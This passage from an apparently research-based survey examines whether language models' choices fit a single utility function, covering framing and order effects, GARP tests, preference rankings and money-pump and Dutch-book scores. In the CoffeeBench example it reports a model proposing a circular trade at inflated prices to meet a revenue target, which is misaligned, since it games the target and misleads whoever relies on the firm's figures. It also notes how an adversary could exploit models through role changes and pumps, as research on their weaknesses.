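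Some of these effects may come from the model recognising a famous experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether gpt-oss-120B would choose a sure outcome or a gamble when the prompt described the outcomes as gains or as losses. When the prompt named the experiment, the model took the sure outcome 99% of the time with gains and 38% with losses, a pattern familiar from human subjects. When the prompt did not name it, the model almost always took the sure outcome either way. The effect was also larger in newly invented scenarios than in the textbook one, so the model wasn't simply repeating a memorised statistic, and it may have learned how people are supposed to behave in such experiments.

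Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a seller's wording affects a model's choices, expressed in money. They asked models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, to choose between two sets of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. To keep position from affecting the result, they listed each product first equally often and added the sentence to each equally often.

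At equal prices, the models chose the product at least 95% of the time with each of six sentences, so the six looked about equally powerful. But the price increases that cancelled their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Some of these sentences contain information, such as a claim that 10,000 customers chose the product, and it can be reasonable to pay more for what that suggests about quality. Models also paid one of the largest premiums for a product with the line "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which is harder to defend because the two lines report the same fact.

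### Changing the facts

*Framing Matters* (2026) criticizes research on language models for often confusing framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts. This criticism applies to parts of Gu, Wang and Han's (2025) *Alignment Revisited*, which compares the principles that models state with the choices they make in concrete scenarios. Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions, each with several scenarios, and calculated how much the probability of following a principle changed between the general question and the scenarios. The average shift was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it usually declined to take a side on the general questions.

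In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to steer a car away from five pedestrians when this would kill one other person, but not when it would kill two. This doesn't contradict the principle, which only covers sacrificing one person. In another example, the general question was whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, but in the scenarios the model had to choose a partner itself. Someone could easily answer these differently without being inconsistent.

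Other variants come closer to a frame effect. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner over the one with the higher income when it played a man called Peter, but chose the one with the higher income when it played a woman called Kate with the same looks and salary as Peter. When asked to explain, it talked about compatibility and did not mention gender. The overall averages mix cases like this with cases where the facts changed, so they do not measure inconsistency.

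### Models that reason first

Position effects grew when Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, although reasoning could reduce frame effects if it led a model to notice that order or wording doesn't matter. The position effect rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B, and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B, it went from 0.31 in favour of the first option to 1.14 in favour of the second. The models also responded more strongly to returns after reasoning, but not by enough to explain the change. Being listed first now affected Llama 3.1 8B's choices as much as about 14 extra points of return.

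These models were not built mainly for reasoning, so they may be a poor guide to models that were. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, on choices between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. A sentence or two before each question suggested that the purchase was either a treat or a practical errand. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the context suggested a treat. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to context, and reasoning did not reliably reduce this sensitivity in the four Qwen 3 models that Sun and colleagues tested with and without it.

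Evidence on order effects is mixed. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models asked to tell an original research proposal from a version with a planted flaw often picked the original in one order but not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects, although it had also identified the flaw in 92% of the cases where it was right. Several models reasoned at greater length and reported less confidence when the original came second. However, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models were less affected by where information appeared among several documents. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for any position when it guessed answers to legal questions from the options alone, while a Claude Sonnet model had the strongest preference of the three models tested.

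The last three studies used questions with correct answers, which reasoning can help a model find. Reasoning may help less when the choice is a matter of taste. None of these studies tested a current flagship model.

### What counts as the same option

So far, we have assumed that a laptop listed first is the same option as that laptop listed second. John Broome gives an example in *Weighing Goods* (1991) where a similar assumption is less obvious. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle only if staying at home after turning down the mountains is the same option as staying at home after turning down Rome.

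Amartya Sen makes a similar point about menus in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one if there are two. The second apple changes the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, yet the guest is being sensible. People can also learn something from a new option. Someone may accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine.

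As Gustafsson pointed out, though, describing the options finely enough can explain away any cycle. If each of the 50 items in Chawla and colleagues' tasks counts as a new option whenever it faces a different rival, there are 2,450 options, and each appears in only one pair, so no choice has any bearing on another. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) cite a related worry of the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, that utility representations are easy to construct. They reply with a test of whether preferences carry over to new cases.

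Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and Broome's solution is much the same. The mathematics of revealed preference can't determine when such a preference is rational. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein face the same issue in *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008), which records each choice with both the menu and the frame. They define a frame as information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, so someone still has to decide what is irrelevant.

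When a model shops for a user, it makes sense to judge its choices by what the user wants. A user who wants a laptop doesn't care whether it came first in the prompt, so an order effect is a real inconsistency. A model could reasonably guess that the first option is better, since people often list their favourite first, but that can't explain a preference between identical portfolios. Experimenters could also remove the basis for this guess by telling the model that the order is random.

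The contexts that Sun and colleagues used are harder to classify. One described a buyer considering an upgrade, and another described a buyer who wanted a routine replacement without overpaying. A model should treat these buyers differently because they have stated different goals. Another pair of contexts differed only in whether the buyer was paying with a gift card or from a bank account, and both specified that the buyer would keep any unspent balance. Models chose the expensive product 36% more often with the gift card. This looks more like a frame effect, although gift card money may be worth less to the buyer because it can be spent at only one shop.

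### Paraphrases and roles

Andrews proposes a practical rule for testing and training. The experimenter first writes the formal problem, with its prices and income, and then describes it in several ways. Violations "count" if they arise because the model responds differently to these descriptions. The model's role stays fixed within each batch.

Counting paraphrases is sensible, because the experimenter knows that the prices and goods are the same. But a model's answers to two wordings of one budget question can never violate GARP on their own. Suppose soup and ice cream both cost $1, and a model with $10 buys eight units of soup and two of ice cream under one wording, and the reverse under another. Both bundles cost $10, so neither choice reveals a strict preference, and the money pump index and the total money pump are also zero. The disagreement can show up only when the wordings are used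 with different prices. The model is then like the earlier shopper who switched between soup and ice cream, whose MPI was 5.5% or zero depending on which price rose. To give violations a fair chance to appear, the experimenter should use every wording at every set of prices.

Pooling the wordings also makes the result harder to interpret. Adding observations can lower the Afriat efficiency index but never raise it, so a model tested with ten wordings will tend to look less consistent than one tested with two. Reporting a score for each wording alongside the pooled score would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the wording.

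The case for holding roles fixed is strongest when the role determines whose preferences the model should follow, since a model choosing investments for a retiree and for a 25-year-old should give different answers. The case is weaker when the role describes only the model, because the user's needs are the same whatever persona the model adopts. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a specialist persona, such as a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. An experimenter who tests only one persona may therefore get an unusually good or bad score.

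Holding roles fixed can also hide bias. Gu and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that a coworker who contributed 5% less than others was insisting on equal bonuses, and asked why. It answered that the coworker wanted more money. When the model was the one who contributed less, it answered that performance is hard to measure. Under Andrews's rule, these answers come from different roles and need not agree. That makes sense if the aim is to test whether one role has coherent preferences. But if the other party in a negotiation can write text that changes the model's role, a test with a fixed role will miss one way that party could exploit the model.

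## How well one utility function fits language models' choices

The first study to put a language model through an economist's consistency test reported almost perfect scores. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 points to divide between two goods at each of 25 randomly drawn sets of prices. They used four pairs of goods, ran each set of 25 choices 100 times, and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. These are the mean scores on the Afriat efficiency index:

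| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, choosing from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

For the fourth column, the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which left the budgets unchanged. For the last column, the model picked one of 11 bundles on the budget line. People's scores also fell with these changes, but by less than the model's.

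A chooser is very unlikely to score 0.998 by luck. When Chen and colleagues simulated choosers who picked a random point on each budget line, 99.9% of them violated GARP. But a chooser can pass the test by following a simple rule, such as spending half the points on each good. With only two goods, a longer cycle never occurs without a direct reversal between two purchases, so the test can't detect a pure three-way cycle like the one among the coffee brands. Each score also covers only 25 choices between the same two goods, so a chooser can score well even if its choices about food are inconsistent with its choices about money.

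Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to GPT-3.5's choices in four tasks, with a weight for each good and a number, ρ, for how readily the chooser switches to the cheaper good. The weights were between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four tasks, and ρ was between 0.47 and 0.52, so the model may well have been following a simple rule. People gave their own payment a weight of 0.74 against a stranger's, whereas GPT-3.5 weighted the two about equally, as it did meat and tomatoes.

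Dividing the points in proportion to the two exchange rates in the prompt produces a weight and a ρ of exactly 1/2. If a point buys three units of meat or one of tomatoes, this rule puts 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes. Chen and colleagues didn't test for such a rule, but it could help explain why the model did so much worse when the prices were restated. With prices in points per unit, following the same rule would mean spending more points on the more expensive good and buying equal amounts of both. After the change, the model's purchases barely responded to prices in two of the four tasks, and in the task with a stranger it tended to buy more of whichever good cost more.

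Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did not noticeably lower the scores, nor did telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a young child, an elderly person or a college graduate. But Wen (2025) found that a specialist persona reduced compliance with GARP, which suggests that some roles matter.

### Trade-offs between moral questions

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) set a harder test with 161 menus and five "goods", which were ratings from 0 to 5 on moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each menu listed 100 randomly drawn sets of five ratings that all satisfied one linear constraint, which works like a budget.

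A random menu may leave out the answer that a consistent chooser would prefer, so Seror did not expect any model to satisfy GARP exactly. He compared each of 39 models with simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers, while chance alone would produce about two. The seven, all from 2024, include a version of GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and a Llama model with only a billion parameters. The ratings that best fitted the seven models' choices were close to the middle of the scale, so their consistency may partly reflect a habit of avoiding strong answers.

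Newer models have done better on moral choices, but not uniformly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models, each on 12 sets of short moral scenarios that varied in severity and order. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of moral principles agreed with the model's majority choices, as weak stochastic transitivity requires. The model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time in only eight sets. Six of those eight were GPT-5.2's, and its choices fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

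### One ranking of 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from choices between pairs of events rather than from budgets. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. They generally asked each question ten times with the options in each order, at temperature 1, and combined the answers into one choice probability per pair.

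They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which the utility of each outcome follows a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's mean is 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. The fitted probabilities can't contain a majority cycle, so any cycle in a language model's majority choices lowers the accuracy of the fit.

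The 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them. After an initial random sample, they repeatedly fitted the utility model and asked about pairs with similar mean utilities and few earlier comparisons.

The fit improved steadily with a model's general ability, as measured by a standard knowledge test. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% when choices are made by coin flip. The larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems, some of which are not good. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it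 would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Some models picked the same letter, A or B, regardless of the order in which the two outcomes were listed. GPT-4o picked A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret picking the same letter in both orders as a learned way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it. Their evidence is that the utility model predicts held-out choices better when they average the two orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split.

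However, averaging would also improve the fit if GPT-4o had a weak preference that was outweighed by a bonus for the first position, as in the earlier laptop example. Making one option slightly better could help test for exact indifference. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still picked A both times, it would have either a preferential gap or a weak preference outweighed by the position bonus.

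### Preferences that do not work as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure in June 2026 with seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. The outcomes were policy proposals and rescues of various numbers of animals or of people of a given religion or nationality. They fitted a separate ranking for each model and topic. The 28 rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the worst predicted 88.9%. The fitted utilities also rose almost perfectly with the number saved.

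They then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing this promise.

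More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. In the rest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing the essays made a clear difference. The models could write better entries, since those written after a plea to try hard beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. The sponsor also affected their writing, as their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor when winning would fund something harmful.

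This result doesn't make the rankings incoherent, since a utility function only has to describe the choices in the dataset. But if the same function also governed how well the models wrote, we would expect better writing for the outcomes they ranked highly. The models may not have treated the competition as real, though the response to harmful sponsors makes that less likely. One utility function fits the forced choices, but there is no sign that it extends to the writing.

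In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) similarly found that standard preference tests did not consistently predict how models played games. They used 15 tests of preferences about fairness, other players' payoffs and the environment, and three games in which individual and group interests conflict. Preferences fitted to choices in one game did help predict choices in the others, so the models' play had some stable structure that the tests did not capture.

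### Improving one of the options

Ajayi and colleagues tested the rankings from *Utility Engineering* by making the outcomes better or worse. If a model chooses A over B, it should also choose an improved A over B. Otherwise it prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A, which is a cycle.

Ajayi and colleagues took 100 of the outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. For example, if the original is a person being happy for ten minutes, the worst version might be a faint flicker of contentment and the best might be happiness more intense than the person has ever felt. They kept only the sets whose versions GPT-5.5 could put in the intended order. They then had models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order of presentation, at temperature zero. A model passes on a set and an alternative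 if the share of times it chooses the set's version over the alternative never falls as the versions improve.

The tests covered 16 model configurations, including Opus 4.6 and three sizes of GPT-5.4, but no current flagship. On average they passed 59.5% of the time, ranging from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could nearly always tell which of two versions of the same outcome was better, picking it 97.3% of the time. In slides about the study, Ajayi and colleagues describe GLM-4.5 Hybrid choosing between a person's happiness and saving one alligator. The model became less likely to choose happiness when the level offered rose from the happiest the person had ever been to happier than ever before.

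Failures of this kind are hard to explain with either a single ranking or a mixture of rankings. If every ranking in the mixture puts the improved version above the original, then any ranking that puts the original above the alligator must also put the improved version above the alligator. Improving an option therefore can't make the model less likely to choose it, unless the model draws its rankings with different probabilities for different pairs.

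The pass rates are still a poor guide to how many cycles a model has. A model fails if its share of choices for the ladder option falls from 90% to 85%, even though it still usually chooses that option and its majority choices contain no cycle. A model that picks the same side against all seven versions passes automatically, because its share never changes. That may account for some of Opus 4.6's success. Its shares stayed notably flat as the versions improved, and with reasoning it had the lowest proportion of statistically significant trends of any configuration, at 58.0%. The base version of GLM-4.5, in contrast, can fail too easily. Ajayi and colleagues scored it from its token probabilities, which are hardly ever exactly equal, so even a tiny dip would count as a failure.

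On average, 77.2% of the tests showed a significant trend, and a version's quality helped predict held-out choices. Most of the models' choices thus moved in the right direction overall, but with reversals.

Ajayi and colleagues also report large differences between topics, with failures most common for religion and personal freedom. They argue that this rules out simple noise, because noise would affect all topics equally. But religion has only one set of versions and personal freedom has three, which is too few to conclude much about either.

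### Size and reasoning

Ajayi and colleagues did not find that larger models were reliably more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% of the time and the full GPT-5.4 only 41.3%. Llama 3.1 8B passed more often than either, at 60.0%. These results suggest that size alone is not enough to make a model coherent. They don't refute the trend found by Mazeika and colleagues, whose models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and developers often train small models on the output of larger ones.

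Reasoning made more difference than size within the GPT-5.4 family:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

However, GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse, and the proportion of significant trends fell by about ten percentage points in all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models choosing the same side against every version.

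Tak and colleagues tested the four axioms of expected utility in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026). Completeness and transitivity apply to gambles as they do to laptops. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that any chance of them, however small, would decide the choice. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to one between B and C. Andrews reports that they found widespread violations, and that models that used additional reasoning tokens complied substantially better.

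These violations are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models value gambles at close to their expected utility. Their measure is an average error over many gambles. A small error can reverse a preference between two almost equally good gambles, and one reversal can violate an axiom.

### Payments that do not agree

Many systems ask a language model what a user would pay for various items, then shop based on the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, measured how well such answers agree with one another. They gave six models a short description of a user's tastes and asked two types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In the second, they named two items with their prices and asked how much the second item's price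 would have to change for the user to find them equally good.

Suppose flight A costs $220 and flight B costs $360. If a model says the user would pay up to $300 for A and $420 for B, then buying A leaves the user $80 better off and buying B leaves them $60 better off. B would have to be $20 cheaper to match A. If the model also says that B could cost $30 more and still match A, the two methods give results $50 apart and lead to different choices of flight.

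Ford and colleagues asked 300 questions 15 times each, in separate sessions, and averaged the answers. For each type of item and description of a user, they then found the dollar values that best fit all the averages. They assumed quasilinear utility but did not otherwise restrict the values. The first three columns of figures below show the typical remaining error as a share of the listed prices. The last two show the share of 48 comparisons in which answers to the two types of question differed by more than sampling error would explain, and the share in which they clearly favoured opposite items.

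| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Disagreed | Favoured opposite items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

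None of the six models is a current flagship. Qwen has the largest error for hotels but the fewest significant disagreements, probably because its answers varied more between sessions, which makes disagreements harder to detect.

The errors for flights look small partly because the fit is flexible. For each user, the values of 19 flights could be adjusted to match 38 average answers. For hotels, only three room values could be adjusted to match 23 answers. The hotel figures are therefore a stricter test of whether one set of values fits the answers, though three rooms are a narrow basis for any general claim.

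Some disagreements may also be reasonable. A user who can't afford more than $2,000 a month has a maximum price of $2,000 for every apartment above a certain quality, even if they like some of these much more than others. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their test excludes such limits, and that people's own stated prices are inconsistent too. They didn't ask people the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models are less consistent than people.

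Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, inferred prices from choices instead. They had models choose one hotel room from each of 240 pairs and fitted a logit model to the answers. The fit gave sensible values for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for four smaller models, which often took the first room whatever it offered, or chose as if a higher price were better. The main results leave out those four, so the reported values describe only models whose choices fitted the logit model reasonably well.

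### Why a good fit leaves room for money pumps

A utility function can predict 94% of a model's choices even if the model often reverses itself, partly because researchers usually combine many answers before they calculate the accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches the majority, so a utility function can score 100% even if the model picks the kayak in only 12 of 20 answers. When GPT-4o always picks option A, its answers average to an even split across the two orders of the items. The utility model fits that split perfectly by giving the car and the $3,000 the same value, but a trader could exploit GPT-4o by always listing the item on offer first.

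High accuracy is also easier to reach when most pairs have an obvious answer. Almost any model will rank a kayak above an asteroid impact, for example. Zhou and Ackerman's results are consistent with this. Accuracy was highest (98.6%) for religious groups, where a choice could be between a thousand lives and one, and lowest (92.1%) for policies, where there were no numbers to compare.

A single ranking could predict a model's choices accurately even if every option belonged to a cycle. Suppose a model chooses among 150 options that fall into 50 groups of three. It ranks the groups perfectly, but within each group it prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A single ranking can then get only one pair wrong in each group, or 50 out of 11,175, for an accuracy of 99.6%. Only about one in 11,000 randomly chosen triples is a cycle, but a trader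 who knows the groups can pump the model whichever option it starts with.

Similarly, a cycle rate just under 1% in the study by Mazeika and colleagues would still allow about 200,000 cycles, because 500 outcomes form more than 20 million triples. To estimate how many of these cycles are among close options, researchers would have to sample triples with similar fitted utilities rather than at random.

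Cycles among close options may not cost much, because a buyer won't pay a lot to swap things it values almost equally. But a model can also lose money when its order is perfectly consistent. Suppose it says that a user would pay $50 to move from hotel room A to room B, $40 to move from B to C, but only $70 to move directly from A to C. All three answers rank C above B and B above A. A trader can charge $50 and then $40 for the two upgrades, and then pay $70 to take C back in exchange for A. The trader makes $20 and can start again, as long as the model also accepts $70 for the return trip. (Giving up a few cents on each trade would give the model a reason to accept.)

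Ford and colleagues tested for this kind of gap by comparing each direct answer with the sum of the answers along a two-step path. The two differed significantly in 6% of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B, 39% for GPT-5.5 and 69% for Claude Opus 4.8. The direct answer and the sum clearly favoured opposite items in at most 4% of comparisons for any model, so a test of the order alone would have missed nearly all of these gaps.

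## Running a money pump on a language model and reading the score

A trader who finds gaps like those in the hotel prices still has to get the model to accept the trades. For most of the scores described so far, the experimenter skips that step, collecting answers in separate sessions and calculating what a trader could have made from them. In a live pump, the model receives one offer after another, and the score is the money it hands over.

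### Computed and live pumps

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper applied exploitation arguments to language models in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025). As Andrews describes their work, a model with incoherent probabilities is open to Dutch books, and a model with intransitive preferences is open to money pumps. The paper's aim, according to its subtitle, is to rectify these vulnerabilities "through rationality". *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) lists it among the work that proposes repairs.

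Repairing a cycle requires choosing which preference to change. Reversing any one of the laptop buyer's three choices removes the cycle, but each reversal leaves a different ranking, and the choices give no reason to prefer one ranking to another. If the wrong choice is reversed, the model could be impossible to pump and still buy its user the wrong laptop.

In a live pump, the model can also see its earlier trades, recognise what the trader is doing, and refuse, none of which appears in a table of separate answers. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market in which language models run the firms, includes a refusal of this kind. Two roasters, one run by GPT-6 Astra and the other by Claude Sonnet 5.5, each had a revenue target of $20,000. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the firms sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, payable in 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5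 declined because the trade had no real economic substance. When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they carried out such a trade in every run, at about 60 times the market price.

This was a circular trade to inflate revenue and not a money pump, since neither firm profited at the other's expense. But it does show that a model may turn down an offer because of what the trade is for, even when accepting would help it reach its stated target. (Neither model is its developer's current flagship.)

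A low live score can therefore come from consistent preferences or from suspicion. To distinguish these, an experimenter can make the same offers both in separate sessions, each stating only what the model now holds, and in a single conversation. If the model pays in the separate sessions but stops paying in the single conversation, its separate choices are inconsistent, but it avoids further losses when it can see its earlier trades. The experimenter also needs to count outright refusals to trade separately, because a model that won't deal with the trader has revealed no preference between the laptops.

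The live trader must also find a cycle before exploiting it. A fair test would search some of the model's answers for cycles, then make the offers. A computed pump skips the search because its arbitrageur already knows every answer.

### Beliefs and preferences

Rabinowicz describes Dutch books and money pumps as attempts to show that a bookie can lead someone who violates a constraint to a guaranteed loss without knowing more than they do. The constraints are on beliefs in a Dutch book and on preferences in a money pump.

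Logic alone determines whether a set of probabilities is coherent. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens must be the sum of their probabilities. No such rule requires a buyer to prefer laptop A to laptop C. That preference can be inconsistent only with the buyer's other choices, so the experimenter has to assume that all the choices come from the same preferences.

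Timing matters less for a standard Dutch book, because the bookie can place all the bets at once, before the bettor can change their mind. An experimenter who collects each probability in a separate session again has to assume that the model's probabilities stay the same between answers. The bettor must also be willing to buy or sell bets at the stated probability, and reporting a 60% chance of rain doesn't commit a model to paying 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

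The forum post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro, none of them current flagships. The models compared 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer bet for a modest prize and a riskier bet for a large one. They often chose the safer bet but put a higher value on the riskier one, even at their highest reasoning settings. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the 1970s.

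Suppose a model values the safer bet at $4 and the riskier one at $5, but is willing to trade the riskier bet for the safer one. A trader sells it the riskier bet for $5, swaps that for the safer bet, and buys the safer bet back for $4. The model has lost a dollar, even though the prompt stated the chances of winning and the model may have had no false or incoherent beliefs about them.

### Arbitrage against forecasts

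The closest working precedent for a money-pump score comes from forecasting. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of logically related events, each in a separate query, and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

The trader deals with a logarithmic market maker, a standard device for running small prediction markets. Moving the price of an event from q to p earns the trader ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. The trader does best by moving these prices to about 45% and 55%, which earns about 0.01 either way. If the model states a for the event and b for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

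−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

which is zero when a and b add up to 1.

Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as the threshold for failing a check, because a forecaster's answers always vary a little between runs. Their ten checks cover negations, paraphrases, combinations of events and conditional probabilities. They tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. One of them, o1-mini, failed more than half of the negation checks.

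They then compared consistency with accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The table shows how strongly a larger arbitrage profit went with worse forecasts across the forecasters they tested:

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
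| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

In the last row, errors on a general knowledge test predicted forecasting accuracy almost as well as the combined arbitrage score did. Much of the link between arbitrage score and accuracy may therefore exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The conditional check predicted accuracy much better on both sets, but it is one of ten checks, and the sample of forecasters was small.

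Consistency is also easier to improve than accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaces its answers with the trader's corrected prices. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on the others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. Paleka and colleagues left intransitive preferences for future work.

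Andrews and Sarkar replaced the separate checks with a single calculation. For each event i, the trader chooses a stake bᵢ, which is negative for a bet against the event. The score is

max over b of minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1,

where pᵢ is the model's stated probability, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The trader looks for the bets with the best worst-case profit per dollar staked, which a linear program finds quickly. The score also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one of them.

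In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges for a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges together. The last number should equal the sum of the first two, but it is 0.0334 higher. The trader stakes a third of a dollar on each of three bets and makes about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

Fifteen models answered questions about the next day's return for 100 combinations of stock and date in late 2025. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for gpt-oss-120b to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the rankings by profit and by accuracy were similar, with a correlation of 0.91. The 15 models include Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but no current flagship.

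The results depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions, so a score from this method describes both the model and the way it was questioned. When they put all 14 events in one prompt, the profit from gpt-oss-120b fell almost to zero. It rose significantly when they added an irrelevant note, such as one saying that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

### Must next-word predictors be exploitable?

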